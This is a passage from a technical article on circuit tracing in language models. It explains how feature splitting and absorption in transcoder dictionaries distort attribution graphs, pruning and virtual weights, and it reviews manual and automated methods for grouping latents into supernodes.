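$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder row, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ is the linear map through the frozen attention heads and residual connections between source and target. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying the threshold.

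Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT doesn't model what causes the errors. In one example, the model refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attended where it did. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph has strong edges from "Sally" latents to the output "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this by expanding each attention score into a sum of products, each between one latent at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. Splitting adds terms to this sum. If one feature is split into three active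 latents at the first position and another into four at the second, a single interaction becomes twelve terms.

### Influence and pruning

Roughly a hundred CLT latents fire at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues decide what to keep by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge, then scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$.

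The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If a latent supplies 40% of the output's input and a token supplies half of that latent's input, the path from the token through the latent has a strength of 0.20. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in the rows of $B$ for the likely next tokens, weighted by those tokens' probabilities.

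To prune the graph, the researchers sort the nodes by influence, express each node's influence as a fraction of the total, and keep nodes until the running total would exceed a threshold (0.80 by default). They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way with a threshold of 0.98. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a node threshold of 0.80 left 55 nodes and 0.95 left 236.

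One latent's influence on another predicts fairly well how ablating the first affects the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts. But pruning ranks nodes one by one, so the pruned graph depends on how the dictionary divides a feature.

### Siblings that are active together

Sibling latents often fire on the same input, although in the idealised form of splitting they never do. Ameisen and colleagues found three latents active on "Digital" in a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The three respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

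*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines a latent in GPT-2 Small that helps the model repeat the "M" of "WebM" when "Web" appears a second time. One latent for the earlier "M" supplied 35.0% of its activation. The next seven, which also indicated an "M" or a single capital letter, together supplied another 33.0%. This divides one edge among several latents, as splitting within one dictionary would, although these latents come from dictionaries at several points in the model.

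In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe an open library for drawing these graphs, and one of the examples published with it is a clearer case of several latents in one dictionary. For a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they grouped thirteen latents, all active at the last token, under "Spanish / non-English text". Four are in layer 24 and three in layer 25, so repetition across layers can't explain all thirteen.

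The same problem appears in models that process images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B and frequently saw many near-duplicate visual latents firing in one graph, though they don't report how many. They suspect the cause is using a separate transcoder for each layer. An image also occupies 256 positions in this model, so one latent can produce many nodes even without splitting.

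Dividing an edge among sibling features loses none of its total weight or influence until the graph is pruned. If $k$ siblings write the same vector and each fires at $a/k$, each edge has weight $aw/k$. The weights add up to the original weight $aw$, and the influences add up to the original influence.

Suppose that five nodes have influences of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and that a larger dictionary splits the most influential one into six siblings of 0.05 each. With a threshold of 0.80, pruning gives:

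| Dictionary | Influences in order | Running total | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| Six siblings | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, then six of 0.05 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, … | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and two of 0.05 |

When one latent represents the main cause, it accounts for 40% of the influence that remains in the graph. After it splits into six latents, only two stay in the graph. They are its weakest nodes and together account for 12.5% of the remaining influence. The nodes with influences of 0.15 and 0.10 now enter the graph, although their influence hasn't changed, and the graph has twice as many nodes.

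Raising the threshold to 0.95 would keep five of the six siblings. On a real prompt, it would also add many other nodes, as the increase from 55 to 236 suggests.

A fixed cut-off can do worse. Ge and colleagues remove every node whose attribution score, its estimated contribution to the output, is below a chosen value, and stop tracing backwards at that node. If the numbers above were attribution scores and the cut-off were 0.10, this method would keep all five original nodes. After the split, it would remove all six siblings and lose any earlier nodes that affect the output only through them.

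Splitting can also inflate a cause's calculated influence, because the calculation uses absolute values. Suppose two latents contain parts of the same feature and contribute +0.5 and −0.2 to a target. Their net effect is +0.3, but their absolute values add up to 0.7, which reduces the shares of the target's other inputs.

### Siblings that are active on different prompts

When siblings fire on separate inputs, each graph may look tidy, and the problem appears only when researchers compare graphs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be, but every latent fired on only some of them. The latents also appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

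This is a small test with one word, and the comparison between CLT sizes is qualitative. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone checking whether a mechanism generalises. If a node from one graph is missing from the next, the model may have used a different mechanism, or it may have used the same one while a sibling feature activated instead.

Ge and colleagues found a larger difference between two versions of a single task. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and still does if the first two names are swapped. The circuits for the two versions used the same attention heads but completely different SAE latents. The circuit relied on a latent for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" came second, and on one for people or objects likely to be the main topic when "Mary" came first. The researchers see these as two mechanisms, although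 they call their interpretation non-rigorous.

According to Hanna and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits for many inputs into one account of a task. Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits, which predate attribution graphs, require a dataset for the task and estimate each latent's effect on a chosen measure of performance. Averaging over that dataset doesn't help, because absorbing latents and sibling latents that each fire on few prompts have small average effects.

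*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models plan a word before choosing the article in front of it. For example, a model that plans to say "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" should first write "an". The paper classified latents by their role on each prompt instead of matching individual latents, so different latents could play the same role on different prompts. A latent counted as a planning latent if it was active at the last token and either raised the probability of the planned word or the start of it, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten examples that activated that latent most strongly.

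Setting these latents to zero reduced correct uses of "an", and multiplying their activations by five increased them. Neither intervention had much effect where the right answer was "a", the more common article. Multiplying the activations of random latents did not increase correct uses of "an".

The method makes prompts comparable, but counts of latents still depend on the dictionary. When the 4B and 8B models failed on "an" prompts, they had far fewer planning latents active than when they succeeded. This could mean the model plans less on those prompts, or that fewer siblings represent the same planning. Hanna and Ameisen also measured the proportion of influence that flows through the planning latents, and on "an" prompts it tended to be larger when the model was right. This proportion is the safer measure because dividing a latent into siblings doesn't change it, as long as the set includes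 all of them.

### A specific node in place of the general one

Absorption can put the wrong node in the graph without changing the number of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". On a prompt about New York, a graph would contain a latent for New York where a reader would look for one for U.S. cities.

The toy weights from Chanin and colleagues' proof show what happens to the edges. Let $p$ be the parent feature and $c$ the child, and suppose that an MLP passes both on unchanged. A transcoder with full absorption has a parent latent whose encoder reads $p - c$ and an absorbing latent whose encoder reads $c$ but whose decoder writes $p + c$. If two earlier nodes supply $p$ and $c$ with strength 1, the edges are:

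| Latent | Edge from the source of $p$ | Edge from the source of $c$ | Pre-activation | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | +1 | −1 | 0 | nothing |
| Absorbing latent | 0 | +1 | 1 | $p + c$ |

A later latent that reads $p$ gets an edge of 1 from the absorbing latent, the same as it would get from a clean parent latent. The weight of that edge is correct, and only the absorbing latent's label is misleading. The graph is wrong further back, where the source of $p$ has no edge to the absorbing latent, so anyone tracing $p$ back through this MLP would arrive at the source of $c$.

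The replacement model would also wrongly predict what happens if researchers remove $p$ from the MLP's input and leave $c$. The absorbing latent would still fire and write $p$, whereas the MLP itself would not. The error doesn't show up on ordinary text, because the child never occurs without the parent.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. A trained encoder for an absorbing latent might also read some of $p$. On a word like "short", the token embedding may supply both the word and its first letter, so tracing back would still lead to the right token. The problem should be worse where the model computes the parent and child features separately.

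### Silent latents

The parent's latent doesn't appear in the graph because attribution graphs include only active latents by default. Its activation is zero, so its outgoing edges would be zero too. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this limitation when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. Latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents, so explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why a "can't answer" latent was inactive.

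Researchers who suspect a particular silent latent can add it to the graph and examine its incoming edges. For the parent's latent in the table, they would find +1 from the source of $p$ cancelled by −1 from the source of $c$. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, similarly decomposes a latent's pre-activation because the contributions still sum to it when the latent is inactive.

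A reader could mistake this for the model suppressing the parent feature. Suppression is part of the proposed mechanism for the "can't answer" latents, but in absorption the feature remains in the activation and another latent writes it. Measuring $p$ in the MLP's output would distinguish suppression from absorption.

Choosing which of millions of inactive latents to examine is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on latents active in at least one prompt of each pair. A search for an absorbed parent should use a second prompt that contains the parent feature without the child. For "short", a good partner would be another word that starts with S and activates the parent latent.

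They also suggest searching for latents that a single ablation would activate. In the table, ablating the absorbing latent would not activate the parent's latent, because both read the same input and the ablation changes only the output. Ablating the earlier source of $c$ would activate the parent's latent.

### Weights across prompts

Attribution graphs describe one prompt each. To find connections that hold on every prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also study virtual weights, which leave out attention and multiply what one latent writes directly by what another reads:

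$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle .$$

Many large virtual weights connect latents that never fire together and so seem to play no part in the model's behaviour. The researchers call this interference. To reduce it, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

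Suppose a source feature splits into $k$ siblings that write the same vector and are active equally often, on separate inputs, while the target is active. Each sibling then gets $1/k$ of the original target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). If the target splits in the same way, each source sibling keeps roughly the full value with its matching target sibling and gets zero with the others, so $k$ narrow rules replace one general rule.

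The correction also removes evidence that the siblings belong together. Siblings write the same vector, so their virtual weights to any given target are identical, and a researcher could use this to recognise them. But TWERA sets the weight to zero for every sibling that never fires with that target, just as it does for interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive virtual weights connected latents that never fired together in their sample. They took this to suggest interference, but some of those weights may come from siblings instead.

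TWERA hides absorption in the same way. In the toy example, the child's source has a negative weight to the parent's latent, but under full absorption the source and that latent never fire together, so TWERA is zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by co-activation misses cases where one latent consistently prevents another from firing.

The researchers had more success when they limited the inputs. For two-digit addition, they kept only latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. They could also plot exactly which problems activated each latent, which isn't possible for latents that respond to ordinary text.

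### Do such graphs misdescribe the model?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The nodes for a model's internal steps are latents from a dictionary.
2. For some steps, the model uses a single variable, such as "the next word is 'during'".
3. The dictionary represents that variable with several latents, or with a latent for something more specific.
4. Readers take each node to be a separate variable in the model.

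If all four are true, the reader comes away with the wrong number of causes, or with the wrong ones.

Premise 1 is true by construction, except for the error nodes. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how the reader interprets the graph. Ameisen and colleagues treat individual latents as partial contributors to a mechanism and combine related ones into supernodes, so premise 4 doesn't hold for them. But pruning treats nodes separately before anyone reads the graph, so it can remove some of the related latents, and even a careful reader can't recover them from the pruned graph.

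Premise 3 has good support if the model has the single variable, since the "during" test, the three "Digital" latents and the thirteen latents for Spanish text all fit the premise. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 2.

Two results from Chanin and colleagues directly support premise 2 for absorption. They built the general feature into their four-feature experiment, and their ablations on "short" showed that the model used the general feature on that word.

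Splitting is more open to dispute, because siblings may correspond to real differences. Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility that their "during" latents represent different kinds of context for the word. On this view, the two circuits that Ge and colleagues found for the "Mary" prompts are a discovery that studying attention heads alone could not have revealed.

Addition provides the best example of several nodes that are all needed. Suppose that a single latent had to detect sums of 5 directly from two numbers. Its pre-activation would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

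$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4) .$$

A latent that reads the two numbers directly adds up a separate input from each, so its combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equals its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so it must also fire wrongly for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The calculation therefore needs an intermediate step, and the same is true of the model's own neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed latents for answers that end in 5. A graph that merged the latents for these sums into the answer would hide part of the calculation.

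The effect of CLT size doesn't settle the dispute. As the CLT grows, its latents become narrower while the model stays the same, so the number of nodes depends on the dictionary. But a larger CLT could be finding distinctions that a smaller one missed. Larger CLTs reproduce the model's most likely next token more often, but they were no better at predicting how perturbations spread through the model, and in some respects slightly worse. If narrower latents were closer to the model's own variables, one might expect larger CLTs to predict these effects better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation explains much of the error in the size of the effects, so the result is weak evidence against the narrower latents.

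The two sides may also both be right. The model could have a general variable for "the next word is 'during'" and carry information about the context for other purposes. A sibling's decoder vector would then contain both:

$$d_i = s + r_i ,$$

where $s$ is the part that all the siblings share and $r_i$ is the rest.

### An experiment to separate the two

A swap would test whether the model uses $r_i$. It requires two prompts that end in "during" and activate different siblings. On the first prompt, the experimenter leaves $s$ in place, subtracts the first sibling's $r_1$ and adds the second sibling's $r_2$ with the same strength. In the control, a random vector of the same length replaces $r_2$.

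If the siblings are pieces of one variable, the swap should change the output and later latents no more than the control does. If they represent different contexts, the change should fit the second prompt, for example in the words the model predicts after "during". The probability of "during" might depend on $s$ alone in both cases, so measuring only that probability would not be enough.

Sibling features could also write the same thing but have different causes. The model might have separate routes to "during", in which case graphs for different prompts should show different earlier nodes. To test this without relying on the dictionary, researchers could estimate one "during" direction from six of the twelve prompts and remove it on the other six. If the probability of "during" falls, the prompts share a variable. Researchers could then disable the attention heads and neurons that produce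 this variable on one prompt and check whether it also disappears on the others.

Kamath and colleagues report evidence of this kind for a simpler case. Between "Aunt" and "Sally", they found many edges from "Aunt" latents to latents for "the last token was Aunt", and the same few heads carried nearly all the strong edges. We would expect this if the edges were parts of one mechanism. Shared heads don't prove this, though, because a head can carry different information on different prompts, as Ge and colleagues believe happens in the "Mary" task.

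Training dictionaries from several random seeds would be another check. If the boundaries between sibling features move from one seed to the next, they can't all be boundaries in the model. Stable boundaries would be harder to interpret, because regular patterns in the training text could produce them even if the model didn't use those boundaries.

The usual way of validating a graph can't replace these tests. When researchers change a latent while keeping attention frozen, its direct effect on the next latent will almost certainly match the edge, because both depend on the same fixed weights. This would be true of a sibling as well as a latent for the whole variable. The "during" test doesn't settle this either, since it recorded only which latents fired. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions come closer because they show that a set of planning latents affects the choice of article, but changing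 the whole set at once doesn't show whether one member could substitute for another.

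## Grouping latents into supernodes

When several nodes in an attribution graph represent one cause, researchers usually group them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues call such a group a supernode and draw it as a single box. Each node in it is one latent at one position in the prompt. Grouping undoes much of what splitting does to a graph, but it helps less with absorption, because a latent that writes two features can't be divided between groups.

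### Grounds for forming a group

The prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" ends with an opening bracket and an N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, latents for each of the last three words feed latents that promote that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for "Digital" and "say _A" for "Analytics". The underscore stands for any single letter. Later layers have latents for "say DA_" and "say DAG".

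Ameisen and colleagues treat the three latents that fire on "Digital" as one unit because, on this prompt, all three only pass on the word's first letter. The differences between them might matter on a prompt about digital cameras.

The researchers choose how to group latents based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They may group latents that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output tokens, or have similar edges. They generally also want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push any later node in the same direction.

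A supernode can include latents that aren't siblings. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains latents that respond to "Michael", to the full name and to other celebrities. It also contains a latent that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on Jordan's name. These latents share a role on this prompt but might be unrelated on another.

The number of latents to group also depends on the dictionary. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with single-layer transcoders had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent can write to every later layer, so the CLT graph had Copenhagen latents only in layer 1.

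### Edges between supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source supernode $S$ to a target supernode $T$ as a weighted average over the target's nodes:

$$E(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} x_j\, r_j}{\sum_{j \in T} x_j} , \qquad r_j = \sum_{i \in S} R_{ji} .$$

Here $R_{ji}$ is presumably the share of node $j$'s input that comes from node $i$, as in the pruning calculation, so $r_j$ is the share from the whole source group. These shares may keep the signs that pruning discards, since the published supernode diagrams include negative edges. The weight $x_j$, which the researchers call "frac_external", would then be the share of node $j$'s input from outside its own supernode.

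Take two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two targets, $t_1$ and $t_2$, with positive edges throughout. Suppose that $t_1$ is earlier in the model and supplies most of $t_2$'s input:

| Target | From $s_1$ | From $s_2$ | From $t_1$ | From other nodes | Weight $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0.30 | 0.20 | none | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $t_2$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two sources together supply 0.50 of $t_1$'s input and 0.20 of $t_2$'s. The edge is

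$$\frac{1.00 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.20}{1.00 + 0.40} = \frac{0.58}{1.40} \approx 0.41 .$$

A plain average of 0.50 and 0.20 would be 0.35. The weighted average is higher because $t_2$ mostly repeats what $t_1$ has already passed on, so $t_2$ gets less weight. In a chain like the Copenhagen one, this stops the later latents from diluting the edges into the group.

The formula handles split sources and split targets differently. It sums over the sources, so if $s_1$ split into three siblings that each supplied 0.10 of $t_1$'s input, the total would still be 0.30. But it averages over the targets, using weights that don't depend on how strongly each target fires or how much it influences the output. If $t_1$ split into two latents with the same inputs, the edge would rise from 0.41 to 0.45, even though the model hadn't changed.

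### Testing a group by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues check a supernode by multiplying the activations of all its latents by the same factor, then measuring the total activation of the other supernodes and the effect on the output. A factor of 0 would be an ordinary ablation, but they usually use −1, which reverses the sign of each activation.

CLT latents complicate this because each one writes to several layers. If the researchers added the change at every layer as the model ran, they might count it twice, since what an MLP writes in layer 3 may already depend on what they changed in layer 2. They avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers and holding the MLPs to those values. But later supernodes within the range then can't respond normally. For each supernode, the researchers end the range at whichever layer suppresses the output most, so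 their results show the largest effect they found rather than a typical one.

On the acronym prompt, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced "say DA_", as expected from the graph. On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode strongly affected the score for "basketball". Suppressing either one had a smaller effect on the other, which fits a graph with two parallel paths.

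The addition experiments suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a separate pathway for the last digit, but they do not explain exactly how it works. When the model added 36 and 59, suppressing the supernode for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the supernode for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

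The researchers often had to use negative factors because setting latents to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. A simple model shows why that would call for negative factors. Suppose a supernode supplies a share $q$ of a feature's effect on a later node, and siblings outside the group or reconstruction errors supply the rest. Multiplying the supernode's activations by $M$ leaves

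$$1 - q + qM ,$$

which is zero when $M = -(1-q)/q$. A group that holds half of the feature's effect needs a factor of −1, and one that holds a sixth needs −5.

Ameisen and colleagues used both of these factors to explain a result on the acronym prompt. Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a larger effect at −5. They attribute the weak effect partly to the "say _A" supernode containing a single latent, while supernodes such as "say D_" contain six, and partly to "say _A" influencing the output indirectly, through "say DA_".

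This doesn't show that the one latent holds a sixth of the feature, since weak outgoing edges would also require a large factor. But it makes comparisons between supernodes at a fixed factor hard to interpret. A supernode may have a small effect because the model hardly uses the feature or because the researchers collected only a few of the latents that represent it.

### Automating the work

Annotating a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering latents on their decoder vectors or on the graph's adjacency matrix, but judged in 2025 that no automated method covered the range of groups they needed. This fits the variety of criteria they use to group latents. Decoder vectors show what latents write but not when they fire, and the edges of one graph describe only one prompt.

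Researchers have since tried to group nodes by their effects over many prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although their method doesn't depend on that choice. For each neuron on each prompt, they record how much every input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. They then calculate two cosine similarities for each pair of neurons, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and set negative values to zero.

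The researchers combine input and output similarity with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get 0.18, where an ordinary mean would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. They average the result over prompts and use it to cluster the neurons.

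They tested the method on questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposing effects on the output tokens. With k-means, a standard clustering method, the figure was 14.4%, and the cluster sizes were far more uneven. However, the new method's clusters weren't clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also have to choose the number of clusters.

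The averaging could miss siblings because it covers only prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit. If there are no such prompts, Arora and colleagues set the similarity to zero. Applying this rule to latents would give a similarity of zero to siblings that fire on different prompts. The clustering might still join them through a third latent that overlaps with both, but such a latent may not exist.

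### Grouping by description

A language model can also group latents from descriptions of them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, used GPT-5 mini to annotate graphs of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent in a pruned graph, the annotator wrote a description from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then grouped the latents in three steps:

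1. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and proposed supernodes.
2. It assigned the remaining latents in batches of 50, leaving irrelevant ones ungrouped.
3. It removed or merged supernodes and moved misplaced latents.

This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with roughly 585 latents. Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library. They also used a language model for the scoring. In latent detection, the model read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one member among ten latents. In text detection, it had to pick the five of ten texts that activate a member.

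| Grouping | Latents grouped per graph | Latents per supernode | Latent detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 latents | 26.9 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 latents | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 207.5 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Guessing would score 10% and 50%. The automated groups score much higher on latent detection, but that comparison favours them because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from latent descriptions and the test also uses latent descriptions, whereas a person may group latents by their edges or position. Text detection depends less on the descriptions, and the automated and human groups score about the same on it. Both tests measure whether a group is easy to describe, not whether its members do the same thing in the model.

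The researchers also tested the pipeline on 100 two-hop prompts, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model can answer by first recalling Texas, the intermediate hop, and then its capital. The intermediate hop was a US state in half of the prompts and a country in the other half. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate hop on 97 prompts. On two others it missed relevant latents that were present, and on the last one the pruned graph contained no such latents. Setting the supernode's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

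The result of 97 out of 100 is good evidence that the method works on this task and that the groups contain latents the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the groups are complete, because a supernode with two Texas latents would count as a success even if the graph contained ten. The pipeline also ignores each latent's layer, position and edges. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture the known steps.

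### Grouping by response to other prompts

Descriptions are based on the texts that activate a latent most. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026, revised from a 2025 preprint), Birardi and Paulo instead measure how latents respond to probe prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five of these, keeping the original prompt's structure but varying its content. For the Dallas prompt, one is "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas".

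Fixed rules then assign each latent a role. A latent that peaks on the same content word in every probe detects that word, while one that peaks on a few related words represents a broader concept. A latent that responds diffusely across the prompt represents a relationship. The rules also identify "say X" latents, which are in the later half of the model and peak on function words just before a particular content word. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

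One latent in layer 20 peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so from that prompt alone it could be a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", each time shortly before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo's rules therefore label it "say capital".

On the Dallas prompt, their method grouped 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, while a human annotation grouped 21 into five. The replacement score, which is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that flows through grouped latents, was 0.53 for the automated version and 0.30 for the human one. The difference mostly reflects how many latents each version includes. The score doesn't measure whether the groups are right, because moving latents from one group to another would leave it unchanged.

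Birardi and Paulo use a better test. They take the graphs of two prompts, suppress the supernodes for one prompt's subject, and add the latents from the other prompt's supernodes, by default at 20 times their original activation. If the groups are right, the model should give the other prompt's answer. With the Dallas prompt as the target and a prompt for each of the other 49 states as the starting point, their supernodes made the model answer Austin in 40 cases. The human supernodes did so in 38 cases, and random latents matched for number and layer did so in none.

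The human-annotated groups achieved this with far fewer latents, so the automated method's much larger groups seem to have added little. This may be because high amplification can make up for sibling latents that a group leaves out.

Having developed the method on state capitals, they applied it unchanged to three other kinds of two-hop prompt:

| Prompts about | Swaps tested | Successful swaps | With random latents |
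|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

High influence alone doesn't explain the successes. When Birardi and Paulo ignored the labels and chose the most influential latents until their total influence matched that of the supernodes, only 4.2% of the swaps between states worked. The success rates also depend on tuning. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a better amplification factor if the default failed, and counted the best result. They tuned the random latents the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a single intervention chosen in advance would succeed less often.

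### What grouping repairs

Grouping siblings that fire together can restore their total effect. In the pruning example from the previous section, a latent with an influence of 0.30 split into six siblings with 0.05 each. As a group, they would again be the most influential node. But researchers normally prune before they group, so the group's total leaves out any siblings that pruning removed. Grouping first would solve this, as long as the calculation didn't count influence twice where one member acts through another.

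Grouping helps with interpretation and steering as well as tidying the diagram. In the acronym example, a reader who saw only one of the three "Digital" latents would underestimate how much the model relies on that word, and suppressing that latent alone would probably have a weak effect.

Absorption is harder to repair than splitting. An absorbing latent that writes both the parent feature $p$ and the child $c$ has edges to later latents that read either one. If a researcher puts it in the parent's supernode, that supernode gains edges to latents that read only $c$, which the parent feature doesn't affect. If the researcher puts it in the child's supernode, the child appears to cause what the parent causes.

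Interventions on the group have the same problem, because multiplying the absorbing latent's activation by −1 reverses its contribution to both features, whichever supernode it belongs to. Grouping also would not restore the edge from the source of $p$ that was missing in the toy transcoder.

It would be possible to divide the edge instead of assigning the whole latent. An edge is linear in the source's decoder vector $d$, so for a single-layer transcoder

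$$a\,d^{\top} J\, e_t = a\,(d\cdot p)\,p^{\top} J\, e_t + a\,(d')^{\top} J\, e_t ,$$

where $d'$ is again the decoder vector with the parent's direction projected out. A researcher could assign the first term to the parent's supernode and the second to the child's. This requires a value for $p$, which could come from a linear probe. The decoder vector of the parent's own latent might also do, since in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment it still pointed in the right direction. In a real model the parent and child directions may overlap, and then the division would only be approximate.

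None of the automated methods described here divides a latent in this way, and they would probably also struggle to recognise an absorbing latent. The absorbing latent for "short" fires on that word and its variants, so a description based on its strongest examples would mention the word but not its first letter. Birardi and Paulo's rules would name the latent after the token on which it peaks, which would also miss the first letter. Arora and colleagues' method would record the latent's effect on the letter S, but would compare it with the "starts with S" latent only on prompts where both appear. These are predictions from how the methods work, because nobody has tested them on a task for which researchers have measured absorption.

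### What grouping hides

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether their supernodes make sense. The latent descriptions behind a group can also be wrong. At one point, they thought a latent that detects "6 + 9" detected sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the example texts. If they had grouped it with the latents for such sums, the supernode would have hidden the intermediate step. The coarse labels for arithmetic in Patel and colleagues' work suggest that this is a particular danger for methods that rely on descriptions alone.

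Adding up edges can also hide opposing effects within a group, because they offset each other in the total. Ameisen et al. and Arora et al. both try to avoid grouping latents with opposing effects. The right grouping may still differ between targets, since two latents can push one output in the same direction and another in opposite directions.

Grouping can also hide the order of the steps. In the single-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, some Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. If all the Copenhagen latents go in one supernode and all the Denmark latents in another, edges run in both directions between the two. This creates a loop, which the original graph does not have because each latent only affects later ones.

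How finely to group latents depends on the question. Patel and colleagues instruct their annotator to decide based on the prompt. For the Dallas prompt, the annotator might merge latents for the surrounding Southern states but keep Texas separate. For a prompt about New Orleans, a Louisiana latent would need its own group. Both groupings could be right, but researchers couldn't use them to compare the two graphs.

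### Checking a group on other prompts

A supernode drawn for one prompt contains only latents that are active on that prompt. If different siblings fire on another prompt, as in the "during" test, the supernode may have few or no active members.

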